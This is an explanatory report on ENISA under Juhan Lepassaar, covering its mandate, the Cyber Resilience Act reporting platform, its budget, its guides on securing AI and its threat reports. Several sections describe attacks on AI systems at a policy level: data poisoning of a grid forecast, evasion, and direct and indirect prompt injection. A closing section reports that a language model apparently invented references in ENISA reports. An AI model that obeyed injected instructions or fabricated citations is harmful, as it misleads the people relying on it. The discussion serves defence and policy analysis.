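# Juhan Lepassaar and ENISA on AI and cybersecurity

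## Juhan Lepassaar and the powers and resources of ENISA

Juhan Lepassaar is an Estonian official who has headed the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) since October 2019. ENISA advises EU institutions and national governments on protecting computer systems, helps them coordinate when attacks happen, and runs services that the 27 member states share. Its work involves artificial intelligence because attackers can break into AI systems or trick them, and because AI models can help people find and exploit weaknesses in other software.

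A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. A patch is a change to the product that removes the flaw. The product's maker usually sends it out as an update. Much of cybersecurity policy concerns the time between the first exploit and the patch, and who gets to know about the flaw in the meantime.

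Lepassaar came to the agency from EU policy work. ENISA's *Curriculum Vitae* of its director lists him as deputy director for EU affairs in Estonia's Government Office from 2006, then as director and EU adviser to the prime minister from 2008 to 2013. He then joined the European Commission, the EU's executive, in the cabinet (personal staff) of the transport commissioner, Siim Kallas. From 2014 he headed the cabinet of Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president responsible for the digital single market. In that job, according to ENISA's official biography, *The Executive Director*, he led the preparation and negotiation of the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 regulation that gives ENISA its permanent mandate.

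ENISA's Management Board, on which every member state has a seat, chose Juhan Lepassaar as executive director in July 2019, and he took office on 16 October. The Cybersecurity Act sets the director's term at five years and lets the board extend it once. Lepassaar's first term ended in October 2024, and the second can last until October 2029.

### What ENISA can and cannot do

ENISA was founded in 2004 and worked under temporary mandates for its first 15 years. The Cybersecurity Act made it permanent and widened its tasks, which are mostly supportive. The agency advises on policy, prepares certification schemes, and organises exercises in which officials rehearse their response to a large attack. It also supports the network of member states' computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs).

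ENISA also contracts private security firms in advance for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. These firms help respond when a severe attack hits a critical sector or an EU institution.

The act gives ENISA no power to fine a company, search its offices or order a product off the market. National authorities have those powers. Germany, for instance, plans to make its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, the supervisor for connected products, and the draft law provides 141 posts for the job, according to *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* (Seyfferth, 2026).

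The same division applies under NIS2, the EU directive that sets security and reporting duties for organisations in critical sectors such as energy, health and public administration. Each member state writes the directive into its own law and enforces it. ENISA helps governments with that work and brings national authorities together sector by sector.

NIS2 also required ENISA to build the European Vulnerability Database, which the agency launched in 2025. This public catalogue lists what users can do about each flaw and whether attackers are exploiting it. In the same year ENISA became a "root" in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, the international system that gives each known flaw its own identifying number. A root oversees the organisations that assign these numbers. On 2 December 2026 the French open-source company XWiki became one of those organisations under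 ENISA, and it can now number flaws in its own products directly, as LorinaB (2026) explained in *XWiki et CryptPad*.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

ENISA's largest new service comes from the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU law that sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". These include both hardware and software, from baby monitors and smartwatches to apps (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents affecting the security of a product, as well as actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. This requirement also applies to products already on the market. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that a researcher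 or an AI model has found but that nobody has yet used in an attack.

Manufacturers file their reports through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA built and operates. The 15 October 2026 version of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the platform sets out the steps. Suppose a French maker of baby monitors learns at nine on a Monday morning that intruders are using a flaw in its camera software.

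1. By nine on Tuesday, 24 hours after becoming aware, the company must send an early warning.
2. By nine on Thursday, at 72 hours, it must send a fuller notification with general information and a first assessment.
3. Within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available, it must send a final report. If the patch takes six weeks to write, the final report may arrive eight weeks after the first warning. For a severe incident the final report falls due one month after the 72-hour notification.

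The company files only once, however many countries it sells in. It files with the CSIRT of the member state where it mainly makes decisions about the security of its products, in this example the French one. A manufacturer with no such base in the EU uses the first of these that applies: the country where its authorised representative covers the most products, the importer's country, the distributor's country, or the country with the most users. If it picks the wrong CSIRT, it may have to file again.

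The platform shows the report to the chosen CSIRT and ENISA at the same time. The CSIRT then uses the platform to pass the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. It also shares some of the information with the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the law.

In "particularly exceptional circumstances", however, the CSIRT that first receives a report may delay passing it on, or withhold it, including at the manufacturer's request. The CRA allows this where attackers have used the flaw only in that CSIRT's country, where sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or where spreading the information would create a high and imminent risk. If the manufacturer marks one of these conditions in its 72-hour notification, ENISA receives only partial information until the CSIRT releases the rest. The Commission adopted more detailed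 rules for such delays in December 2025, and neither the Council nor the Parliament objected, according to the minutes of a Commission expert group.

ENISA published the platform's address on 10 September, one day before the duty began, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The first version works only in English and has no interface for companies' systems to file automatically, so a person has to type in each report. If the platform is down, manufacturers must wait to file, but they may contact their CSIRT directly in the meantime.

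The platform also miscalculates the deadline for the next report. It counts 48 hours from when the early warning arrives, which matches the legal deadline only if the company took the full 24 hours allowed for that warning. If the baby-monitor company sends its warning at 1 p.m. on Monday, the platform will show the next report as overdue from 1 p.m. on Wednesday, 20 hours too early. ENISA acknowledges the fault and says a future release will correct it.

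ComplexDiscovery pointed out in September that the CRA's article on penalties is not among the provisions that took effect early, so on the face of the text its fines apply only from 11 December 2027. On that reading, the CRA's own fines cannot be used to enforce the reporting duty during its first 15 months.

The number of reports received is not public. ENISA's questions and answers give no count, and the agency has until September 2028 to produce its first trend report. The German government's first review, which heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarised on 1 December, found that the reporting process was running but with gaps in testing bodies and capacity. This finding covers only one country and does not show whether manufacturers report everything they should.

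### Money and staff

ENISA had a budget of about €26.7 million for 2025, a little under €1 million per member state. Its *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026) states that the agency committed 99.96% of this budget and filled 98% of the posts in its staffing plan. Twenty-one people joined during the year, and staff turnover rose from 4.49% to 6.42%. By comparison, the German draft law would create 141 posts in a single national agency for one EU law.

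ENISA handles more money than its regular budget shows. In 2025 it also signed contribution agreements worth €28.1 million with the Commission's digital department, more than its entire regular budget for the year. Under such an agreement, the Commission pays the agency to carry out a particular task. One such agreement funds the Cybersecurity Reserve. These agreements let ENISA grow quickly, but the agency cannot freely move the money to other work, such as a team to study a new kind of AI model.

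In his foreword to the same report, dated June 2026, Lepassaar does not ask for more money, staff or authority, though it would be a natural place to do so. He lists achievements, calls the vulnerability database "an essential tool designed to substantially improve the management of vulnerabilities", and thanks the staff and the board. The list of achievements comes closest to an argument for more resources, since the database, the CVE role and the Reserve are all new tasks that need staff.

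In its assessment, the Management Board accepts that ENISA needs more specialised expertise with a working link to the member states. It also tells the agency to intensify its work under the CRA, notably on open-source software, to prioritise its own security plan, and to bring staff turnover below 5%. The growth in ENISA's tasks is better evidence that it is short of resources than its near-perfect spending rate is, because the Commission sets agencies a spending target of 95% and they have every reason to meet it.

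More posts would not be enough if ENISA could not fill them with the right people. In a February 2026 interview, European Science-Media Hub's *Cybersecurity threats*, Florian Pennings, one of Lepassaar's senior managers, put the EU's shortage of cybersecurity workers at 300,000. He compared that with a peak of 3,100 graduates a year from the university programmes ENISA tracks. At that rate, closing the gap would take almost a century, not counting people who retrain from other jobs. Pennings also said that ENISA "very much depends" on expertise from the private sector. That dependence is especially awkward for AI, because the companies that know the most about the strongest models are the ones that build them.

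### The proposed new Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2019 act. Under the proposal ENISA would issue early alerts about threats and, together with the police agency Europol and the national CSIRTs, help organisations recover from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. It would also run a single entry point for the incident reports that companies must now file under several EU laws. A separate part deals with suppliers from countries that the EU considers a security risk, above all in telecoms networks. These tasks would involve ENISA more directly in live incidents than its advisory work does, but none would let it fine or inspect a company.

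It came with amendments to NIS2. Large customers often send their suppliers long security questionnaires, each in its own format, and Commission guidelines would standardise them. Organisations hit by ransomware would have to disclose, when an authority asks, whether they paid, how much and to whom. SZA (2026), a German law firm, still described both changes as proposals in a client note of 13 August 2026. The Parliament and the Council have to agree on the texts before they become law. Until then, ENISA has its 2019 powers and any that laws like the CRA have added.

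### Two objections to a stronger agency

Governments guard their security powers closely, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state alone. A government may not want ENISA or 26 other governments to learn immediately that intruders are inside a product its ministries use. The usual reply is that the product is also sold in other countries, and that a CSIRT that sees only its own country's reports will be slow to recognise a wider attack. When the Science-Media Hub asked Pennings where the EU most needed stronger coordination, he first mentioned shared situational awareness.

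The CRA mostly resolves this in the governments' favour. The national CSIRT validates the person who files, receives the report and decides whether to hold it back. ENISA runs the reporting system, but in the most sensitive cases it may be allowed to read only part of a report. The Management Board, where the governments sit, says in its assessment of 2025 that there would be no common awareness at all without the member states' support.

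Security researchers and companies raised the other, technical objection while the EU was still negotiating the CRA. A platform that collects reports of exploited flaws before patches exist is a list of working ways into European systems, and so a target for spies and criminals. Part of ENISA's answer is that users must log in with a second proof of identity, and that the agency and its partners tested the platform's security before launch and plan to retest it. By law, ENISA must also tell the CSIRTs and the Commission if anyone breaches the platform. The stronger answer is that manufacturers must report only vulnerabilities that some attacker already has, so a thief would gain less than from a store of flaws that no attacker had found.

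That answer is partly right, but it is much worse for every attacker to know about a flaw than for one to know. The answer will also become weaker once ENISA adds voluntary reporting, which it plans to do in a later phase, because anyone will then be able to submit vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. A thief would want those entries most, and AI tools that find flaws quickly could supply many of them.

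## ENISA's guidance on securing AI systems and its place in EU law

Between December 2020 and June 2023, ENISA published four main guides on protecting AI systems from attackers, all of them voluntary. For most of that time the EU was negotiating the AI Act, its regulation on AI, and ENISA wrote the last two guides partly to prepare for it.

ENISA published a worked example with the last guide, *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), which shows its recommendations more concretely than the guides do. It describes an electricity supplier that has to match supply to demand. Every day, one model forecasts how much power wind and solar farms will produce the next day, and another forecasts how much customers will use. Staff compare the two forecasts on a dashboard and decide whether they also need conventional power plants. Both models use machine learning, which means they find patterns in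 past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

The consumption data comes from smart meters. A device called a concentrator adds up the readings for an area, removes names and addresses, and sends the totals to the supplier's central data store.

### From a list of threats to a list of defences

*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), ENISA's first guide to securing AI systems, is mostly an inventory. It divides the life of an AI system into 12 phases, from setting a business goal through collecting data and training the model to maintaining it in use. It sorts the things worth protecting into six groups, including data, models, people and software tools. It then lists 74 threats in eight categories, which cover accidents, outages and legal disputes as well as attacks.

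ENISA aimed to establish a shared vocabulary and left the defences for later, calling for a "toolbox" of concrete measures. In a footnote, it also assumed that the sources of data were already secure. This is a large assumption, because the attack in the grid example begins at the source.

A year later, ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) set out the defences. The agency and its expert group reviewed more than 200 documents and sorted 40 common algorithms by how they learn, what data they use and what problems they solve. They also cut the long list of threats to six, with seven sub-threats.

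In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, or with the model itself, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Someone who labels thousands of dog pictures as cats can teach an image model to confuse the two. In evasion, the attacker causes a large error by making a small change to the input of a model in use, without altering the model itself. ENISA's example is an image on the wall of a house that makes a self-driving car brake suddenly. A poisoned model stays wrong until someone repairs or retrains it, while evasion affects only the inputs the attacker alters.

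The other four threats are repeated querying of a model to extract information, leaks of the data or the model, tampering with software components, and malfunction.

The 2021 guide links each threat to the weaknesses that let it succeed, and each weakness to security measures, or controls. It also shows in which phase to apply each control. It lists 11 weaknesses that allow poisoning. One is that nobody looks for poisoned samples in the training data, and an obvious control is to remove suspicious samples before training. Of the 37 controls, 16 are specific to machine learning. The rest are more ordinary measures, such as limiting who can log in.

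ENISA acknowledged that the machine-learning controls "are not validated in depth". Some also have side effects. For example, a model whose decisions people can understand is easier to audit but may also be easier for an attacker to fool.

### What existing standards cover

The third guide, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), looked at how far technical standards could support the coming AI Act. It argued that because AI is essentially software, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, can reduce some of the risks if someone explains how to apply them to AI.

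Bezombes and colleagues found gaps in standards for tracing the origin of data and AI components and for measuring robustness. They also found no standards for the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI systems under the act. They warned that some topics were still being researched and were perhaps not mature enough to standardise fully. ISO/IEC 27001 would help the electricity supplier decide who may open the data store, but it would not specify how many false readings a forecast should withstand.

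In a launch statement carried by ENISA's *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, Lepassaar said the questions raised by AI come down to "our capacity to assess its impact ...". He added that adequate standards would help protect AI systems and their data. This is reasonable, but the report he was launching had found that some of the standards he was relying on did not exist, and it is hard to monitor whether a system is robust without a measure of robustness.

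The fourth guide, ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023), began with a request from the Commission, which wanted to know what good practice already existed. ENISA's *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*, the launch announcement, sets out its three layers:

1. General security of the organisation's computers and networks. The electricity supplier would keep its servers and meters up to date.
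2. Security specific to AI, such as checking the training data for poisoning.
3. Security specific to the sector, here the consequences of a wrong forecast for the grid.

ENISA mainly recommends that organisations add AI security to their existing practices instead of building a separate system. ENISA also surveyed the national authorities on their AI security practices and found their readiness low.

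Lepassaar's statement at the June launch was more cautious than his earlier one. According to ENISA, he spoke of balancing security and system performance, and said of generative AI that "we are ready to get up to speed", which suggests that the agency still had some catching up to do.

### Poisoning the grid forecast

An attacker could spread a worm, a malicious program that copies itself, through the supplier's smart meters and make them report unusually high consumption. The concentrators would add the false readings to their totals, which would enter the historical record the supplier uses to train its next model. That model would overestimate demand, so the supplier would arrange too much power. ENISA rates the severity of such a disruption as high and considers a shortage the worst outcome. An attacker could presumably cause a shortage by making the meters report too little consumption.

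ENISA proposes several controls against this, and most of them cost something.

| Control | How it works here | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check readings at the concentrator | Compare each reading with the customer's past use, the contract and other customers, and adjust abnormal ones | The readings are still personal data at this point, so the checks raise privacy problems |
| Combine several models ("bagging") | Train models on different years and combine their forecasts, so that one poisoned model has less influence | Older years resemble the present less, which makes the forecast less accurate |
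| Train on more years of data | Dilute the false readings | Accuracy may fall, and dilution does less against a hidden trigger in the model |
| Test the trained model | Replace a week of summer weather with winter weather; a forecast that barely changes is suspicious | The test may need a lot of computing |

The last control is the least convincing. ENISA wrote in the grid example that the control has no effect on system performance, but it had warned in its 2021 guide that the technique can be very slow and may be infeasible for large datasets. The guide also described the technique as a check on models that sort things into classes, while the grid model predicts a quantity.

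A patient attacker could also raise thousands of readings by a few per cent each, and every one might look normal. Once the concentrator has merged the readings, the supplier would struggle to find out which meters had sent false ones, and ENISA acknowledges that anonymous data makes investigations slower.

ENISA accepts that some risk remains but considers it smaller because the model only assists staff. They have other indicators, such as the minimum amount of power they need, and can go back to their old methods for about half a week if the system is down. These fallbacks are a good safeguard against a wildly wrong forecast but help less when the forecast is only slightly wrong, because nobody has a reason to switch the system off.

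The example's list of threats omits evasion, which comes first in the 2021 guide. An attacker could mislead a model that had not been poisoned by falsifying tomorrow's weather forecast. ENISA covers part of this problem under another heading, where it considers an attacker breaking into the service that supplies the weather data.

### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and tampering with ready-made components used in training.

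These are largely the threats in ENISA's guides. ENISA's first guide appeared four months before the Commission proposed the act in April 2021. That timing does not prove that the guide shaped the article, since researchers already used the same terms. The article contains no numbers, so providers need standards or guidance to know what "appropriate" means for a particular system.

The grid forecast may not fall under Article 15. ENISA, working from the draft act, presented it as a way to examine high-risk systems more closely. The final act counts AI as high-risk when it is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, describe such components as directly protecting infrastructure or people, and give the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A forecast that helps staff decide how much power to order probably doesn't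 fit that description. It would be much more likely to count as high-risk if the supplier used it to disconnect areas automatically and prevent damage to the grid.

The act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws, delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act itself, including electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

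### Standards and the two other routes to compliance

A provider may argue from first principles that its system satisfies Article 15, but it is easier to rely on a presumption of compliance, under which the authorities treat the system as meeting the requirement unless they find otherwise. Providers usually get this presumption by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

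The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they later aimed for the end of 2026. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft during 2026, so following it gave no presumption of conformity with the Act. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote its *Cybersecurity guideline* while the omnibus was still pending. The guideline refers providers to ISO/IEC 27001 in the meantime, roughly as Bezombes and colleagues had suggested in 2023.

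Article 12 of the CRA offers another way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that is also a product under the CRA is treated as compliant if it meets the CRA's essential security requirements, its manufacturer has proper processes for handling vulnerabilities, and its CRA declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of the last condition, the manufacturer still has to deal with poisoning and evasion, but can do so within one set of paperwork.

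The CRA's main requirements, which cover products supplied on the EU market, apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules start for listed uses. ENISA's electricity supplier builds its models with its own data scientists and runs them on its own servers, so it probably could not use this route for the forecasting system. The manufacturers of the smart meters, however, would have to follow the CRA, and better security in the meters would make the worm harder to spread.

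Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them. The presumption applies only if the Commission has published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal.

No EU cybersecurity certification scheme is designed to assess the security of AI systems. Under the Cybersecurity Act, ENISA drafts schemes and the Commission adopts them. The one in operation, EUCC, covers hardware and software products such as smart-card chips. An EUCC certificate could show that a chip in a smart meter is secure, but not that a forecasting model can cope with poisoned data.

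The scheme for cloud services has stalled. ENISA published a draft in December 2020, and governments then disagreed over whether the highest level should exclude providers subject to foreign laws. ENISA has been working on a scheme for 5G networks since 2021. The Commission has also asked it for schemes covering digital identity wallets and managed security services.

In 2023 ENISA was examining whether an AI certification scheme was needed and feasible. The Commission has not publicly requested one since. EUCC took effect in February 2025, more than five years after the Commission requested it in 2019. At that pace, an AI scheme requested now would arrive after 2030. The Commission's proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act would normally give ENISA 12 months to draft a scheme, but even with that deadline, certification is unlikely to help many AI providers by December 2027.

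ENISA's formal role under the AI Act is small. Article 67 makes it a permanent member of the Advisory Forum, alongside the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the three European standards bodies. The forum advises the Commission and the board of member states. A recital says the Commission should cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI. Neither lets ENISA decide whether a system complies with the Act.

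### Guidance from before chatbots and agents

ENISA published its first two guides before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the other two in the next seven months. The guides mostly cover models that classify or predict. Companies now also use chatbots, and agents that read documents, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf.

These systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that override what its user or developer wanted. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or web page. Evasion is the closest match among ENISA's six threats, but its definition refers to small changes in an input, while a prompt injection can be a whole paragraph of plain English.

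Some of ENISA's 2021 advice still works well, such as giving each user and component only the access it needs, which is if anything more important for an AI agent. Other advice is harder to apply to chatbots. ENISA suggested that a model should return only its answer and not the probability behind it, to give attackers less to study, but a chatbot reveals far more than that in an ordinary conversation.

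AI agents would also weaken ENISA's reassurance about the grid. If the supplier let an agent read the forecast and order the power, the staff who were supposed to notice an unusual number in it might never see it.

There is little sign that ENISA has revised the guides. ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence and Next Gen Technologies*, its overview of this work, lists no AI report later than a 2024 study of cyber insurance, though the list is only a selection. A more direct update came from ETSI, the third European standards body. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline requirements for AI security and covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. However, the Commission did not ask ETSI to write the AI Act's standards, and following this one does not by itself give a presumption of compliance with the Act.

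ENISA's Advisory Group brings together experts from industry, universities and public bodies. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, its members Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) asked the agency for a practical guide to securing AI systems, two years after ENISA had published its fourth such guide. They also asked for minimum security baselines for different types of system, measurements to go with them, and a simple risk worksheet for small companies. Their opinion does not represent ENISA's official position.

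The request for measurements concerns the same gap that Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023. The opinion covers newer attacks only briefly. It lists prompt injection among the AI weaknesses that need special attention but does not explain how to stop it. The group could not ask for an AI certification scheme, because the Cybersecurity Act excludes certification from the subjects on which the group advises, so it recommended methods for evaluating AI systems instead.

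Beltrán Pardo and colleagues went furthest when they suggested an oversight body, modelled on the EU's aviation safety agency, that could order changes to an AI system or keep it off the market until any problem was solved. ENISA has no such powers, and they asked it only to help work out the technical side. They also argued that ENISA needed the skills and strategy to deal with AI across all its work, and that extra projects would not be enough.

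The group also made a more modest proposal for a process to report, check and disclose vulnerabilities in AI systems, possibly as part of ENISA's existing one. The usual process is designed for flaws that a manufacturer can patch. The electricity supplier could patch its meters, but its model would still be poisoned. It would have to find and remove the false readings and retrain the model, and the group wanted ENISA to write standard steps for that recovery too.

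## AI in ENISA's threat reports and before the 2024 European elections

Every autumn ENISA publishes the Threat Landscape, its main report on cyberattacks in the EU. It covers attacks that have already happened, unlike the agency's 2020 guide to AI threats, which listed ways someone might attack an AI system. In the October 2023 edition, however, the main point about AI was a warning about the June 2024 European Parliament elections. ENISA feared that propagandists would mislead voters with chatbots and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people.

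In his statement at the launch, Lepassaar said that trust in the elections depended on secure infrastructure and reliable information. These are separate problems, because a deepfake can mislead voters without anyone breaking into a computer, and attackers can target a website that publishes results without using AI.

### The June 2024 vote

In November 2023 ENISA, the European Parliament, the Commission and national authorities rehearsed their response to attacks on the 2024 European elections. In March 2024 the member states updated their joint handbook on election security with ENISA's help, and the Commission asked the largest online platforms to label deepfakes.

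Lepassaar gave a more specific warning in late May, when he told the Associated Press that disruptive attacks in the EU had doubled between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and that some targeted election-related services. Many came from groups backed by Russia.

That warning proved fairly accurate. When the Netherlands voted on 6 June, attackers hit the websites of several Dutch parties with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with traffic and make it slow or unreachable while they last. A pro-Russian group claimed responsibility. The attacks did not affect the votes, which the Dutch cast on paper.

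The warning about deepfakes was less accurate. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 11 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the European elections and the French elections that followed, and no evidence that they changed a result. The preparations may have helped, but nobody has shown how much.

A more serious case came six months later, when Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election after the intelligence agencies presented evidence of Russian-linked interference. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) describes the interference as a mixture of coordinated social media campaigns, "AI-driven misinformation" and alleged cyberattacks. It does not separate the effect of AI from that of the other methods, and a coordinated campaign can do a lot of damage with human-written posts.

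### How ENISA counts attacks

ENISA's analysts collect incidents mainly from open sources. Member states and companies in the agency's partnership programme add anonymised information. The analysts then classify each incident, for example by type, target and apparent motive. If an account mentions only "private companies", they record the sector as unknown. In the 2025 edition, 28.5% of incidents had no specific sector.

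The resulting percentages describe the attacks that ENISA heard about. Groups that carry out DDoS attacks or demand ransoms often announce their attacks, while spies try to stay hidden. According to Boutemeur and colleagues, reports of espionage campaigns typically appear six months to more than four years after the event.

ENISA's incident count is a poor measure of how much harm each kind of attack does. Suppose that in one week activists take a town hall's website offline for an hour and spies break into a foreign ministry. The activists boast about their attack, so ENISA counts it as one incident. The break-in may not become public for another three years, and it would then also count as one incident.

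Boutemeur and colleagues also caution that a rise in reports about a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than a rise in attacks. This is a particular problem for AI, which interests almost everyone. AI use is also hard to detect, since the victim of a well-written scam email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### What the 2025 edition found

The 2025 edition covers 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. DDoS attacks made up 76.7% of them, and hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, carried out most of these attacks. ENISA considers the impact of these campaigns very low. Intrusions, in which attackers get into a system, made up 17.8% of the incidents.

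Phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or running malicious software, was the most common way in, at about 60% of observed cases. Exploiting vulnerabilities came second at 21.3%. Nearly 70% of those cases led to an intrusion, compared with 27% of the phishing cases, though ENISA does not know how most of the phishing cases ended.

ENISA gave its section on AI the title "Predictable use of AI", and most of the examples are indeed old methods made easier:

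- Criminals write phishing emails with language models, imitate people's voices on the phone and get help with malicious code. Some use commercial chatbots, while others use versions with the safeguards removed, such as WormGPT.
- Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea have used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mainly as research assistants. One North Korean group created convincing LinkedIn profiles with AI and used it to communicate with the organisations it was targeting.
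- Fraudsters set up fake websites for popular AI tools, including DeepSeek, and infect the people who try to download them.

ENISA was more worried about malicious AI systems that criminals run on their own servers, where no AI company can watch or block them. Its example is Xanthorox AI, which appeared in 2025. The agency was right to call such systems "allegedly" stand-alone, because people who sell criminal tools have reason to exaggerate.

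Attackers also targeted AI systems themselves, hiding malicious software in machine-learning models that developers download. Researchers showed how to slip instructions into the configuration files that AI coding assistants read. But Boutemeur and colleagues concluded from public evidence that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise them. ENISA's four guides on securing AI systems mostly deal with attempts to compromise them, the less common problem.

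The AI section does not show how many of the 4,875 incidents involved attackers using AI. Its only statistic on the prevalence of AI use comes from a private company.

### The 80% figure

ENISA wrote in the summary of the 2025 edition that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing "reportedly represented more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide". Social engineering means manipulating people instead of machines, for example through emails, phone calls, text messages or fake job interviews.

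The AI section of the same report makes the narrower claim that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". Its footnote cites the 2025 *Phishing Threat Trends Report* by KnowBe4, which sells security training and an email filter called Defend. KnowBe4 found that 82.6% of phishing emails had used AI.

In its summary, ENISA applied a finding about phishing emails to all social engineering and described the emails that one company had analysed as activity "worldwide". KnowBe4's data came from the product Defend, so it covers emails sent to organisations that had bought Defend and does not measure the number of scam phone calls.

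The original figure is also weak, because KnowBe4 does not explain how it decided that an email had used AI. Its announcement says only that the emails "exhibited some use of AI", which could cover anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a whole campaign. The average phishing email in the data had about 188 words, which is little text for judging whether a machine wrote it.

KnowBe4 links AI to "polymorphic" campaigns, in which attackers send many emails with small differences so that filters do not recognise them. Several of its examples are subject lines that end in random characters, which a simple program can produce without AI. The company says its AI-powered filter is the answer, so it benefits if customers believe that most phishing now involves AI.

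KnowBe4's figure is poor evidence that most phishing emails involved some AI by 2025, and there is no evidence for ENISA's broader claim. The claim about emails is still quite plausible, since language models were cheap and good at writing them.

### The 2026 edition

ENISA released the next edition, the *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, on 22 September 2026. It covers January to December 2025, so the first half of 2025 falls within both editions. ENISA (2026) again found that DDoS attacks were the most common type of incident and public administration the most common target, but their shares had changed a lot.

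| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| DDoS attacks | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Break-ins | 17.8% ("intrusions") | 39.5% ("unauthorised access") |
| Espionage | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Public administration as target | 38.2% | 31.8% |

These figures are shares of a total, so the share of intrusions could more than double without any more break-ins if DDoS attacks fell. For example, 1,000 incidents with the 2025 edition's proportions would include 767 DDoS attacks, 178 intrusions and 55 others. If hacktivists lost interest and launched only 245 DDoS attacks while everything else stayed the same, DDoS would fall to 51% of the total and intrusions would rise to 37%, which is close to what ENISA reported.

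The categories also changed. "Unauthorised access" may include incidents that ENISA did not previously count as intrusions. Business services was the second most targeted sector in the 2026 edition, after not appearing in the top five in 2025. The new figures for phishing (77.8%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (60.4%) add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total, unlike the previous edition's 60% and 21.3%.

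In a brief passage on AI in the summary of the 2026 edition, ENISA found that criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists all continued to build AI into their operations. In its press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, the agency expects attackers to make more use of emerging models. *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the growing misuse of AI alongside ransomware, phishing and attacks through suppliers.

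In the release, Lepassaar said that threats were becoming "more interconnected" and that attackers were spreading their impact across digital services. His statement does not mention AI. This omission fits the data, which end in December 2025 and so do not cover attackers' use of the 2026 models. ENISA (2026) covered those models in a separate paper in July.

### Invented references in ENISA's own reports

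News broke on 8 January 2026, according to the news aggregator Ground News, that ENISA had used AI in its own reports on cyberattacks, with bad results. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, had clicked on the links in two reports from October and November 2025 and found that many did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cited the magazine Der Spiegel. The Mastodon account hatr, whose owner had spoken to one of the researchers, identified the report with the dead links as the 2025 Threat Landscape.

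Links often break for innocent reasons, such as a company reorganising its website. The researchers suspected AI because some of the addresses looked as if they had never existed. One, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name "APT29". Other companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A language model inventing a plausible address could easily make this mistake.

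ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It attributed them to "human errors" and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". The claim that AI invented the references is the researchers' inference, but it is a strong one, because a person who copies an address from a browser does not usually end up with a plausible link to a page that doesn't exist.

"All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers.

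The log at the end of the 2025 Threat Landscape shows that ENISA edited the references in December 2025 and again in January 2026, but gives no reason. On 9 January ENISA (2025) also revised its November report on threats to public administration to correct "some broken links and typos". That was probably the other report the researchers had examined, since the date fits, but neither the log nor the revision notice mentions AI.

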